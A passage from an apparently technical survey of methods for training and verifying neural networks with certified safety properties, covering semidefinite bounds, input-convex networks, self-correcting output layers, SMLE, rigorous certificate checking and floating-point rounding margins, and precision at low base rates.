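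Boxes have no such limit. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof that networks certified with intervals can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. Semidefinite training also has a much weaker record on boxes, both in Soletskyi and Dalrymple's experiments and in the 2018 comparison by Raghunathan and colleagues, where the network trained with a linear bound had the better guarantee. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A loose bound can be the better choice if training can shrink its gap, but on a large ball in many dimensions the gap is too wide for any training to remove.

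### Choosing a method

The table lists one of the larger problems that each method solved with a proof. The methods ran on different computers, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound in the loss, with splitting | 5 | 80 | All states of a system | 32 hours |
| Counterexample loop | 13 | 600 | Program calls with a known range of lifetimes | 25 seconds |
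| Exact output set, in pieces | 2 | 20 | A square | 16 minutes |
| Hybrid zonotope | 2 | 90 | Seven polygons | 8 minutes |
| Semidefinite training | 40 | 240 | A ball holding a whole class | 23 minutes |

A counterexample loop is the natural first choice for a classifier with up to about a dozen inputs, because it adds least to ordinary training and keeps accuracy high. The loop is practical as long as the verifier finishes each check within seconds or minutes. For a ball that contains a whole class, it is probably practical only up to around eight inputs, where α,β-CROWN took 106 seconds per check.

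If the counterexample loop keeps finding new violations, a good alternative for networks with up to three or four inputs, and a possible one for five, is to put a bound in the loss and split the input region. This is also better when a controller and its certificate must be trained together. Hybrid zonotopes are worth the extra computation when the region or the forbidden set has several separate parts and the network has fewer than about a hundred neurons.

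For a network with 10 to 40 inputs, training over a ball that contains a whole class needs the semidefinite bound or another bound that keeps the limit on total length. For images with thousands of inputs, interval training works on much larger networks, but only for small boxes around individual images. At changes of 8/255, it certifies about a third of CIFAR-10 images. Property-driven training works at any of these sizes and is best used to prepare a network for a method that ends in a proof.

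## Networks built so that the property always holds

The methods described so far start from an ordinary ReLU network, whose highest score on a region is hard to bound. Another approach is to design the network so that the bound is easy to compute, or so that the property holds whatever the weights are. These designs usually limit the choice of classifiers or add a step each time the network runs.

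### Convex scores

An input-convex network is a ReLU network with no negative weights after the first layer. The first layer's weights and all the biases can have any sign. Each neuron in the first layer is a convex function of the input. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and applying ReLU keeps it convex because ReLU is convex and never decreases. The same argument applies at every later layer, so the score is a convex function of the input.

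For a convex score f, any points v₁, …, v_k and any non-negative weights λ₁, …, λ_k that add up to 1,

f(λ₁v₁ + … + λ_k v_k) ≤ λ₁f(v₁) + … + λ_k f(v_k)

If f is at most 0 at each of the k points, the right-hand side is at most 0. The weighted averages on the left make up the convex hull of the points, so k evaluations of the network are enough to prove the property on the whole hull. The bound is exact, because the highest value of f on the hull always occurs at one of the k points.

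The two-neuron network g from earlier is input-convex because both its output weights are 1, so its maximum over the square where x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1 occurs at a corner. Its output is 2 at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and 0 at the other two corners, so the maximum is exactly 2. The semidefinite bound on the same square was 2.414.

In higher dimensions, a box has too many corners to check, about a trillion for 40 inputs. A ball is not the convex hull of any finite set of points, so checking finitely many points is not enough. Froese and colleagues describe an input-convex network as the maximum of a finite list of linear formulas aₖ·x + bₖ. The network's maximum over the unit ball is therefore the largest ‖aₖ‖ + bₖ, but the list can be exponentially long. Even for a score as simple as |c₁·x| + … + |cₙ·x|, finding the maximum over the ball means finding the longest of the vectors ±c₁ ± … ±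 cₙ, which is NP-hard.

One way around this is to enclose the ball in a shape with few corners. For any point in the unit ball, the absolute values of the coordinates add up to at most √d. The ball therefore lies inside the hull of the 2d points that are √d from the centre along the axes, and with 40 inputs a proof needs only 80 evaluations. The score

|x₁| + … + |x_d| − √d

is exactly 0 at all 80 points, and a ReLU network with 80 hidden neurons can compute it. On the outer sphere, the absolute values typically add up to about 1.04√d, so most outer points score above 0. The share is about 85 per cent for 40 inputs and 99.9 per cent for 500.

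Without any training, this network matches the overall accuracy of the one that Soletskyi and Dalrymple trained, about 92 per cent at 40 inputs. It works only because the spheres have a simple shape, so Soletskyi and Dalrymple's method may still be needed for other problems. But any result on the spheres should beat this baseline.

No score certified at these 80 points can do better, because the hull contains the other 15 per cent of the outer sphere. In 40 dimensions, a hull that enclosed the ball without including any outer points would need at least 30 million corners.

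When no formula defines a class, the obvious region to use is the convex hull of its known examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If an input-convex score is at most 0 on 10,000 examples, it is at most 0 everywhere in their hull. However, Pfrommer and colleagues cite earlier findings that no CIFAR-10 test image is a weighted average of training images, so a proof on the hull of the training images would cover none of the test images.

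### Certified radii from tangent planes

Convexity makes lower bounds much easier than upper bounds, because a plane that touches a bowl-shaped surface lies below it everywhere. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore give their sensitive class positive scores. Their feature-convex network turns the input x into a list of features φ(x) and applies a convex function g to it. For an input with a positive score, let G be the gradient of g at φ(x). The certificate follows in three steps:

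1. The tangent plane at φ(x) lies below g, so after a change δ to the input, the score is at least g(φ(x)) + G·(φ(x + δ) − φ(x)).
2. The second term is no lower than minus the size of G times the size of the change in the features.
3. The features change by at most K times the size of δ, where K is the Lipschitz constant of φ.

The score therefore stays positive for every change smaller than

r(x) = g(φ(x)) / (K · ‖G‖\*)

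The norm ‖G‖\* depends on how we measure δ. For the Euclidean length of δ, ‖G‖\* is the Euclidean length of G. For the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm), ‖G‖\* is the largest absolute entry of G. For the largest absolute change (the ℓ∞ norm), ‖G‖\* is the sum of the absolute entries of G. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The convex score ‖x‖ − 1.15 satisfies the property on the inner ball and also certifies points on the outer sphere. At every outer point, the score is 0.15 and its gradient has length 1, so the certified radius is 0.15 when the features are the input itself. This radius equals the distance to the decision boundary.

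The semidefinite method could not certify the outer class, because its bound on a sphere also covers the sphere's interior. The tangent-plane proof covers only a small ball around each outer point. With this score, the formula gives the same radius everywhere and so proves the whole outer class at once. A trained network's radii would vary, so each input would need its own computation. In 40 dimensions, covering the outer sphere in advance would take more than 10³⁶ balls of radius 0.15.

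A ReLU network cannot compute ‖x‖ exactly, but Pfrommer and colleagues prove that an input-convex ReLU network can match the labels of any convex score on a bounded convex region, except on a set of arbitrarily small volume. Their approximation always lies below the original score, so it preserves the property on the inner ball.

### Choosing the features

When the features are just the input, the points that score 0 or less form a convex set. A class surrounded by the other class then cannot be the one with positive scores. Pfrommer and colleagues get around this with the features

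φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|)

where μ is an average over the data and |x − μ| contains the absolute value of each entry. K is at most √2 for Euclidean distance, 2 for ℓ1 and 1 for ℓ∞. In a two-dimensional example, these features let them certify a cluster of points surrounded by a ring.

They would not be enough to certify the inner sphere this way, even in two dimensions. With μ = 0, the inner point (0.707, 0.707) is halfway between the outer points (1.294, 0.120) and (0.120, 1.294). All the coordinates are positive, so taking absolute values changes nothing, and the inner point's features are also halfway between those of the outer points. Because the score is convex in the features, the inner point must score 0 or less if both outer points do. The right features depend on the shape of the classes. Squared coordinates would work here, because 1.3225 − (x₁² + … + x_d²) is linear in them and positive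 exactly when ‖x‖ is below 1.15.

### Results on malware and images

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on four pairs of classes. The table gives accuracy on unaltered inputs and the average time to certify one input.

| Task | Accuracy | Feature-convex | Randomised smoothing | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 8 | 99.0% | 0.002 s | 2.2 s | 6.1 s |
| Malware | 97.9% | 0.003 s | 112 s | 6.1 s |
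| Shirts and T-shirts | 83.1% | 0.002 s | 2.4 s | 6.4 s |
| Cats and dogs | 68.0% | 0.002 s | 5.8 s | 9.1 s |

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, so its guarantee holds only with high probability. The α,β-CROWN times are for checking a single radius on a smaller network, with a 30-second limit.

The feature-convex radii were similar to or larger than those of every other method in the ℓ1 norm, but only comparable in the other two. On malware, the ℓ1 radii were about a hundred times as large as those from smoothing. Each pixel in the malware images represents one byte of a file, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a radius of r means an attacker who rewrites up to r bytes cannot escape detection. Pfrommer and colleagues caution that this experiment is mainly an illustration. Reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes without changing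 what the program does. For licensing reasons, the dataset also contained no harmless programs, so the classifier learned to tell one family of malware from 24 others.

The loss of expressive power is clearest in classifying cats and dogs. Without the extra features, the convex network's accuracy was 73.4 per cent on the training images and 57.3 per cent on the test images, not far above guessing. A competing method that controls the Lipschitz constant of each layer reached 76.1 per cent.

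Convexity alone does not explain the poor fit to the training images. Pfrommer and colleagues tried to reconstruct each cat image as an average of all 5,000 dog images, and each dog image from the cats, and always failed by a wide margin. Another of their theorems therefore implies that some input-convex network classifies every training image correctly. They pose finding one as an open problem. Finding it might not help with new images, since the trained network already does much worse on test images than on training images.

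### Correcting the output at run time

*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) leaves the network unchanged and adds a final layer that repairs unsafe outputs. The network produces one score per class, and the highest score determines the label. A safe-ordering constraint requires the scores to follow a specified kind of order whenever the input meets a given condition.

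The main example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that gives one of five pieces of advice. One rule is that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score. The network can still give any of the other four.

The added layer works as follows:

1. Check whether the scores already satisfy every rule that applies to the input. If they do, return them unchanged.
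2. Otherwise, write the combined requirements as a list of alternatives. Each alternative is a set of comparisons, such as "score 2 is below score 0".
3. Go through the alternatives, starting with those that allow the network's top class to stay on top, and choose the first one that does not contradict itself. An alternative contradicts itself if its comparisons form a loop.
4. Rearrange the original scores among the classes to fit the chosen alternative, keeping the top class on top if possible.

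Suppose the scores for classes 0 to 4 are 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500, and a rule forbids class 0 from having the lowest score. The layer can reorder the scores to 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500. Class 0 is no longer lowest, and class 1 is still the network's answer. If the rules for an input contradict each other, the layer returns no answer.

Leino and colleagues prove that the corrected network is right wherever the original was right, as long as the rules always allow the correct class to rank first. If the rules and the correct label conflict, the layer follows the rules and accuracy falls.

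Of the 45 ACAS Xu networks tested, 36 originally broke at least one rule. Adding the layer made all 45 safe with 100 per cent accuracy, while a method that includes a bound in the training loss also made them all safe, but with about 94 per cent accuracy. The comparison favours the layer because the test labels came from the original networks and the rules didn't require changing any of those labels. The layer added 0.26 milliseconds per input, and 0.82 milliseconds on an image classifier with 24 million parameters. The added time depends on the rules and the number of classes, but not on the size of the network.

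For the spheres, the rule would be that "inner" must score above "outer" if ‖x‖ ≤ 1. We can treat the single score f(x) as the score for "outer" and fix the score for "inner" at 0. For example, if f(x) is 2 at an inner point, the layer swaps the two scores, which has the same effect as changing f(x) to −2. With this layer, any network has a recall of 1, and its accuracy on the outer class does not change.

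This works because the condition ‖x‖ ≤ 1 already solves the classification problem. With only two classes, a rule about a region fixes the label of every input there, leaving nothing for the network to learn in that region. The layer is more useful for ACAS Xu, where the condition is easy to check but the network still has to learn which of the remaining answers is best. If no formula defines the class, the layer protects only inputs inside the chosen region. The single box that Kezins and colleagues drew for Llama contains about 23 per cent of similar new prompts.

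### Limiting the last hidden layer

*SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025), short for "safe machine learning via embedded overapproximation", puts the restriction inside the network. It splits the network into a large part that produces a list of numbers z and a final linear layer that computes the score w·z + b. Two small auxiliary models compute a lower and an upper limit for each entry of z. The network moves any entry outside its limits to the nearest limit before the final layer.

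Checking takes little computation because it can ignore the large part of the network. The final layer receives numbers within the limits whatever that part computes. For a given x, the sign of each weight determines which limit gives the worst score, as in Kezins and colleagues' boxes. If the limits are constants or linear functions of x, and the region has flat sides, the check is a set of linear inequalities that a solver can handle in polynomial time. The check is sound but incomplete, since it may reject a safe network because of a combination of values that the network never produces.

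Training uses the projected gradient method, which follows each weight update with a correction towards the feasible set:

1. Take an ordinary gradient step on the loss.
2. Search for the worst violation that the limits allow.
3. Make the smallest change to the final layer that removes the stored violations, and go back to step 1.
4. When ordinary training has converged, repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search finds no violation.

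For example, suppose z has two entries, both between 0 and 1, and the score is 2z₁ − z₂ − 1. The worst case is z = (1, 0), which scores 1. Subtracting 1 from the bias would lower this to 0, but the smallest change to the weights that does so is to subtract 0.5 from both the first weight and the bias. The score becomes 1.5z₁ − z₂ − 1.5, which is never above 0 within the limits.

If step 4 ends without a violation, the property holds for every input in the region. Francobaldi and Lombardi have no proof that step 4 always ends, so they set a maximum number of rounds, and a network that reaches the maximum has no guarantee. In their experiments, step 4 ended without a violation for every network.

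Francobaldi and Lombardi describe SMLE's loss of accuracy as slight. They tested the method on artificial regression problems, on time-series forecasts that must not jump too far between steps, and on classifiers that must not assign incompatible labels together. SMLE was usually nearly as accurate as an ordinary network trained on data corrected to satisfy the property, and sometimes more accurate. On the hardest artificial problems, the ordinary network broke the property on more than half of the test inputs. Correcting each output afterwards also guaranteed the property, but on the label problems it slowed predictions by a factor of up to about 8,000, compared with about two for SMLE. Francobaldi and Lombardi trained each network only once per task and property, so small differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

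*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) extended the method to properties that compare two inputs. These include individual fairness, robustness over the whole input space, and monotonicity, which requires that the output never fall when a chosen input rises.

SMLE is poorly suited to the spheres. If the limits are constants, they apply to every input, so a proof for the inner ball also forces every outer point to score 0 or less. If the limits are linear and each lower limit stays below its upper limit, the worst possible score is a linear function of x. As with unsplit linear bounds, only outer points in a single cap can then score above 0. The cap covers 22 per cent of the outer circle in two dimensions and less than one ten-millionth of the outer sphere in 40 dimensions.

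To do better, the auxiliary models would have to separate the spheres themselves, and models complex enough to do this would make the check hard again. The forecasting and label tasks don't have this problem because their properties apply to all inputs, so constant limits are enough.

### Comparison with unrestricted training

The table compares the designs on the 40-dimensional spheres, with a proof for the whole inner ball in each case.

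| Design | Outer points labelled correctly | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network, semidefinite bound | 84% | About 20 minutes of training |
| Input-convex network checked at 80 points | At most 85% | A convex score |
| Self-correcting layer | Same as the original network | A test of ‖x‖ on every input |
| SMLE with linear limits | Almost none | Limits that do not cross |

If a program can test whether each input lies in X, a self-correcting layer is the simplest choice, and it does not reduce accuracy when X contains none of the other class. But it protects only inputs in X. An inner point moved just outside X, to a distance of 1.0001 from the centre, gets whatever label the original network gives it. Training with a bound is more useful when the finished network has to be safe without added checks. An unrestricted network can also separate classes that no convex score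 can.

An engineer could combine the two approaches by training a network with the semidefinite bound and setting any negative weights after the first layer to zero at each update, which keeps the network input-convex. The bound would prove the property on the inner ball, and tangent planes would give a certified radius to every outer point that the network labels correctly.

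## Checking the certificate of the finished network

Training with a bound ends with a set of weights and a bound that looks negative, but this is not yet a proof. The checks below start with the quickest, so that a bad network fails early.

1. Freeze the weights in the number format the network will run in. Converting them from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers afterwards would change almost every weight.
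2. Attack the network. If a single point of X scores above the threshold, the property is false and there is nothing left to prove.
3. Recompute the bound with an accurate solver, and add margins for the solver's errors and for rounding.
4. If the total is at most 0, store the certificate. If it is slightly positive, lower the last bias or split the region. If it is far above 0, go back to training.

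Soletskyi and Dalrymple describe an attack that could serve for step 2. It starts from 256 random points in the region and stops when the highest score has not risen by more than 0.0001 in 100 steps. Each step follows the gradient of the highest score in the batch. This gradient is zero for every point except the highest-scoring one, so the attack usually climbs from only the best of the 256 starting points. A final check should run gradient ascent from all 256 points, because the highest peak may be near a point that starts with a low score.

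In step 4, lowering the bias is usually simpler than splitting. The last bias, b₃, does not appear in the matrix S, so changing it does not affect the rest of the proof. Splitting preserves the labels but needs a separate proof for each piece. Soletskyi and Dalrymple suggest combining their bound with branch and bound but did not try it.

### Why the bound from training is not enough

The bound U = a·q + b₃ is valid only if S, the matrix built from q and the weights, is positive semidefinite. Training uses a loose tolerance, so it enforces this condition only roughly.

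Another problem is that the algorithm updates q first and the weights last, so the final q was computed for the weights before their last update.

Soletskyi and Dalrymple then run a standard solver through the Python package CVXPY. This removes most of the error, but the solver also stops once its errors are below a tolerance, so the smallest eigenvalue of S is typically slightly below zero.

### Turning an approximate answer into a proof

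Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of S is −κ, where κ is a small positive number. Every matrix P that the relaxation allows satisfies ⟨C, P⟩ = a·q − ⟨S, P⟩. The correction follows in three steps:

1. Adding κ to every diagonal entry of S raises all its eigenvalues by κ, so S + κI is positive semidefinite, where I is the identity matrix.
2. P is positive semidefinite too, so ⟨S + κI, P⟩ is at least 0. This means that ⟨S, P⟩ is at least −κ times the trace of P, the sum of its diagonal entries.
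3. If the trace is at most T for every allowed P, then ⟨C, P⟩ is at most a·q + κT.

No score in the region can therefore exceed

a·q + b₃ + κT

With κ = 10⁻⁶ and T = 200, the margin κT is 0.0002, so a computed bound of −0.0003 proves the property, but −0.0001 does not.

The correction gives a valid bound for any q, even a poor one. In the two-neuron example with the enlarged weights, the old coefficients give S a smallest eigenvalue of −0.0512, and the trace of P is at most 4.42. The corrected bound is 2 + 0.0512 × 4.42, or about 2.23, slightly above the true maximum of 2.2.

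*Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*, by Jansson, Chaykin and Keil, is the standard source for such corrections. Their formula uses the number of rows of P times an upper bound on its largest eigenvalue, whereas the formula above uses the trace. If P has 281 rows and the only known bound on its largest eigenvalue is the trace bound of 200, their margin would be 0.056 instead of 0.0002. Jansson (2007), in *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices*, extended the approach to a wider class of problems and stressed that the calculation can run outside the solver, using only the solver's output.

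Soletskyi and Dalrymple report no such correction, and their results table omits the final bounds, so a reader cannot tell whether those bounds were negative enough to cover one. This is a gap in the proof, but it probably matters little for the accuracy figures, because a tiny bias shift would cover a margin of 0.0002.

### Bounding the eigenvalue and the trace

The computer also rounds when it calculates κ. One way to remove this doubt is to choose κ slightly larger than the computed shortfall and find a triangular matrix L for which LLᵀ is nearly equal to S + κI. A product of this form is positive semidefinite for every L. The checker then calculates the remainder

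E = S + κI − LLᵀ

in exact fractions, which is possible because every floating-point number is a fraction. The smallest eigenvalue of S is at least −κ − ‖E‖, where ‖E‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of E.

A quick estimate of the smallest eigenvalue is not enough, because it can make κ too small. Fast iterative methods return the lowest value they find among the directions they try, which is never below the true smallest eigenvalue but can be above it. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) used such a method to optimise their bound in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, where each step took 0.2 seconds on a large image network. For the bounds they reported, they used a full eigenvalue calculation, which took 5 minutes.

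The trace limit T comes from Soletskyi and Dalrymple's scaling proof. Let t₀ be the radius of the ball, and for each hidden layer let

t₁ = ‖W₁‖·t₀ + ‖b₁‖ and t₂ = ‖W₂‖·t₁ + ‖b₂‖

The proof shows that the diagonal entries for each layer add up to at most the square of that layer's t, so the trace is at most 1 + t₀² + t₁² + t₂². For example, if both weight matrices have norm 3 and both bias vectors have norm 1, then t₁ = 4, t₂ = 13 and T = 1 + 1 + 16 + 169 = 187.

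The relaxation's inequalities add further diagonal entries to P, which could raise T to about 750 for a network with 120 neurons per layer. These entries can be left out if every inequality's coefficient has the correct sign. If a solver returns a coefficient slightly on the wrong side of zero, setting it to exactly 0 and recomputing S fixes the problem.

The norms in this formula must be upper bounds, but power iteration, the common method, approaches a norm from below. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. Each step multiplies the matrix by its transpose, which squares its norm. After several steps, the square root of the sum of the squared entries is a close upper bound on the resulting matrix's norm, and taking one further square root per step gives a bound on the original norm. For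 a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose norm is 2, the bound is 2.236 with no steps, 2.031 with one and 2.001 with two. Murray ran this in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic while tracking the rounding error. The calculation took 19.5 seconds for an image network that had needed tens of hours in exact fractions.

### Why a solver's own report is not enough

Jansson and colleagues give a 3 × 3 example whose exact minimum is 9. The widely used solver SDPT3 reported normal termination with a minimum of 8.90, which is lower than any valid solution can reach. The rigorous lower bound was 8.999.

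In a test of 85 problems from a standard collection, 32 were ill-posed, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to the data could leave the problem without any solution. The solver SDPT3 gave no warning for 27 of them. Ueda and colleagues found that strictly feasible matrices disappear as networks get deeper, so networks can produce similar problems.

The bound needed for a certificate comes from the dual side, where the method of Jansson and colleagues succeeded on all 85 problems. The correction took a median of 4.5 per cent of the solver's time. *VSDP* (Härter, Jansson and Lange, 2012) describes a MATLAB package that computes these bounds and accounts for all rounding errors.

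### The network on paper and the network as run

The proof so far covers a network that calculates with exact real numbers. A computer rounds after nearly every operation, so its result can depend on the order of the operations. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two machines can therefore give different scores for the same weights and input, and even a correct bound on the real-number score may not hold for either of them.

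Jia and Rinard showed that rounding error can invalidate a verifier's claims in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They used a verifier designed to be exact on image classifiers trained to resist attacks. They then tested several implementations of the same network in PyTorch, a common software library, and found images that each implementation misclassified even though the verifier had ruled this out. The implementations had different rounding errors, so each needed its own search for such images.

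Murray asked whether the margin in looser bounds would offset rounding errors. He tested a certifier that uses exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. On three ordinarily trained networks, he found false certificates only for perturbations of about two millionths or less. He also searched ordinary digital images at the usual perturbation sizes and found none.

The result changed when an attacker could choose the weights. Murray produced networks that lost less than two percentage points of accuracy but had false certificates at the usual perturbation sizes. His search refuted 24 certificates for handwritten digits (0.3 per cent of those issued), 204 for clothing (2.5 per cent) and 370 for small photographs (7.9 per cent). A certifier that assumes exact real arithmetic cannot distinguish these networks from untampered ones. The margin for rounding is therefore probably small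 for a network trained by an engineer, but essential for one from a stranger.

### Adding a margin for rounding

Jia and Rinard recommend either modelling the rounding in both the verifier and the network, or using networks that calculate with integers. In its review of earlier work, *TAO* (2025) describes another option, software libraries that always perform operations in the same order but run more slowly. A fixed order makes the score reproducible, but a proof still has to allow for the rounding.

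The most direct approach would be to check the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies general software verification tools for this purpose. Earlier work had suggested that the tools' support for floating-point code does not extend to neural networks.

Murray instead calculates a limit on how far the computed outputs can differ from the real-number ones anywhere in a ball. The limit holds for every order of summation. It grows from layer to layer roughly as follows:

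new error = ‖W‖ × old error + (n + 1) × u × ‖|W|‖ × r

Here n is the number of inputs to the layer, r is the greatest length the input vector can have, and u is the largest relative rounding error of one operation, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. The value of r is t for the previous layer in the trace calculation. ‖|W|‖ is the norm of the weight matrix with each weight replaced by its absolute value. The formula uses absolute values because rounding errors may not cancel where positive and negative weights do. The full formula also has small terms for the biases and requires a check that no number grows too large for the format.

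Soletskyi and Dalrymple do not report the norms of their weights, but the earlier example gives an idea of the size. Take 40 inputs, 120 neurons per layer, norms of 3 for all three layers, and ‖|W|‖ = 12 for the two hidden ones. The error is then at most 0.00003 after the first hidden layer, 0.00043 after the second and 0.0016 in the score. The safety condition becomes

a·q + b₃ + κT + 0.0016 ≤ 0

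For 32-bit numbers, the rounding margin is larger than the solver's margin of 0.0002, but a small bias shift covers both. The rounding margin is about 3 × 10⁻¹² for 64-bit numbers and more than 10 for 16-bit numbers, which makes the bound useless at 16 bits. Murray also could not certify any input at 16 bits.

His own test starts from a score measured on the computer, so it needs one such margin for the step to real numbers and another for the step back. A semidefinite bound already limits the real-number score, so it needs only one margin.

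The table shows how much allowing for rounding reduced the share of test inputs that Murray could certify with 32-bit arithmetic. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset. For the last column, he also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and replaced some worst-case limits with measured values.

| Data | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
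| HIGGS | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the inputs have norms about 200 times those of the perturbations. Rounding errors grow with the norm of the input, while the margin for absorbing them depends on the perturbation. The inner ball should be easier because no input in it has a norm greater than the ball's radius.

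Rounding also affects the inputs. A program that scales a random point to length 1 will often produce a point of length 1.0000001, which is just outside the ball, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Proving the property for a ball of radius 1.00001 avoids this. The same coefficients q still work, and only the length-condition entry of a changes, from 1 to about 1.00002.

### After the weights change

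A certificate applies only to the exact weights it was computed for. Further training, pruning or conversion to another number format voids it, even if test accuracy stays the same. Gilmer and colleagues' network with squared activations, for example, was no longer error-free after further training.

If the weights change only slightly, the checker may not need a new solution. It can keep the old q, rebuild S from the new weights and apply the eigenvalue correction again. If the old certificate had a margin of 0.1 and T is 200, the proof still holds after any update that changes S by at most 0.0005 in norm, as long as T and a·q + b₃ stay the same. For larger updates, the old q is still a good starting point for the solver.

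Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, certify a set of weights in advance. They give each weight an interval and use interval arithmetic to bound the network's average performance on a fixed set of examples for all weights in those intervals. A multiplier method makes the intervals as wide as the performance requirement allows. After any update, the user moves each weight outside its interval back to the nearest endpoint. The guarantee then holds whatever data or training method produced the update.

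The tests covered image classifiers that learned new classes in stages, and the fine-tuning of hate-speech and sentiment classifiers. Networks learned the next task better within intervals saved early in the optimisation than within the wider ones saved later, because the later steps mainly widened the intervals of unimportant weights. Interval bounds also get looser with depth, which can leave the early layers of a deep network almost unable to change.

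This guarantee is weaker than the safety property because it covers only average performance, and applying it to new data adds a statistical margin. With 10,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, the margin for accuracy is about 1.5 percentage points. That margin may be acceptable for keeping an old skill, but the guarantee does not rule out rare errors in a sensitive class.

One could apply the same idea to the safety property by bounding the score over all inputs in X and all weights in the intervals at once. Interval arithmetic would be too loose for this on a 40-dimensional ball, since it fails there even with fixed weights. The limit on changes to S gives such a guarantee for every input, but only for small updates.

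### What the certificate file should contain

A third party should be able to check the proof without trusting the training program or the solver. For a network with a semidefinite certificate, the file needs:

- the exact weights and biases, with a cryptographic hash that identifies them
- the network's structure, its number format and any processing of the inputs
- the region, the threshold, the sign convention and the label for a score exactly at the threshold
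- the coefficients q, the number κ and the triangular matrix L
- the upper limits on the weight norms, and the value of T that follows from them
- the rounding margin, with its assumptions about the hardware and software
- if the region was split, a proof for each piece and a proof that the pieces cover the region.

The checker compares the hash with the deployed network, rebuilds S from the weights and q, confirms the signs of the coefficients, computes the remainder E, and adds up the bound and its margins. For Soletskyi and Dalrymple's largest network, the file would hold about 20,000 weights and biases, 722 coefficients, and 40,000 entries of L, which is roughly half a megabyte in total. The largest calculation is the product LLᵀ, which takes a few million multiplications.

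The assumptions about the software deserve as much care as the numbers. Murray ran his networks with a simple program on an ordinary processor because the TensorFlow library replaces very small 32-bit numbers with zero, which his main theorems do not allow. A computer has checked the proofs of those theorems, but not the 2,000 lines of Python that apply them. A certificate checker can be much shorter because it does not have to find the proof. Anyone who doubts the checker can write another from the description in the file.

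## What the guarantee covers and what it leaves out

A checked certificate proves that the finished network never scores an input in X above the threshold. Nobody has proved that the training method will find an accurate safe network, or that the network it found is the most accurate safe one.

The training problem is not convex, and Ramirez and colleagues point out that constrained solvers lose their global convergence guarantees on such problems and may oscillate or diverge. A bias shift can make the classifier from any run safe, but its accuracy remains uncertain.

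Some evidence suggests that Soletskyi and Dalrymple's certified networks are not the most accurate safe ones. Ordinary training sometimes gave them perfect and safe classifiers that no incomplete verifier could certify, though they do not explain how they established this without a proof, or at what size. If they are right, the certified networks are at best the most accurate of those that the semidefinite bound can certify, and that is also unproved.

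### Reading recall and accuracy

The 40-dimensional network has a recall of 1.0 and an accuracy of 0.918. Half of all points are inner, and it labels all of those correctly, so its accuracy a on the outer sphere satisfies

½ × 1 + ½ × a = 0.918

which gives a = 0.836. The network therefore mislabels 16.4 per cent of the outer sphere, or about one outer point in six. Over the eight network sizes, this share ranges from 6 per cent (at d = 10) to 17 per cent (at d = 15). Soletskyi and Dalrymple conclude that they reached 40 dimensions "without compromising accuracy or safety", which is true of safety but generous about accuracy.

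The 16.4 per cent figure is also rough. If the test used 256 points, as seems likely, the figure comes from 21 mistakes on about 128 outer points, and the true rate could be between about 11 and 24 per cent.

The distance theorem of Gilmer and colleagues limits how far errors can be from typical points at a given error rate. They state it for the inner sphere, but it applies to the outer one if we multiply the distance by 1.3. For an accuracy of 0.836, Φ⁻¹ is 0.98, so the limit is about

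1.3 × 0.98/√40 ≈ 0.20

A typical outer point therefore has a mislabelled point within roughly 0.2 of it on the same sphere, while two random outer points are about 1.8 apart. This limit applies to any classifier with this error rate, and a trained network's errors may be even closer. Someone who wants to overwhelm the people checking the alarms could easily produce such errors.

### Precision when the sensitive class is rare

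Recall and the error rate on the outer class do not depend on how common each class is. Precision does. It is the share of inputs labelled sensitive that really are sensitive. If a share π of all inputs belongs to the sensitive class, then a network with a recall of 1 and this error rate has a precision of

π / (π + 0.164(1 − π))

| Sensitive share of inputs | Accuracy | Precision | False alarms per true one |
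|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91.8% | 86% | 0.16 |
| 1 in 10 | 85.2% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 83.8% | 5.8% | 16 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83.6% | 0.6% | 164 |

If 1 in 100 inputs belonged to the sensitive class, a classifier that never raised an alarm would be 99 per cent accurate, compared with 83.8 per cent for the certified network, but it would miss every sensitive input. For half of the certified network's alarms to be real at that frequency, its error rate on the other class would have to fall from 16.4 to about 1 per cent.

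Whether an application can tolerate 16 false alarms for each true one depends on what happens after an alarm. Scott and Nowak (2005), in *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, suggest that the operator of a network intrusion detector could match the number of alarms to the resources available to examine them. If a million inputs arrive and 1 per cent are sensitive, the certified network would flag about 172,000 at its measured error rates. Checking only those, instead of all million, greatly reduces the work if the second check is a short look by a person or a slower program. The same error rate would be unacceptable in a mail filter that deletes what it flags, or in a car that brakes for one harmless scene in six.

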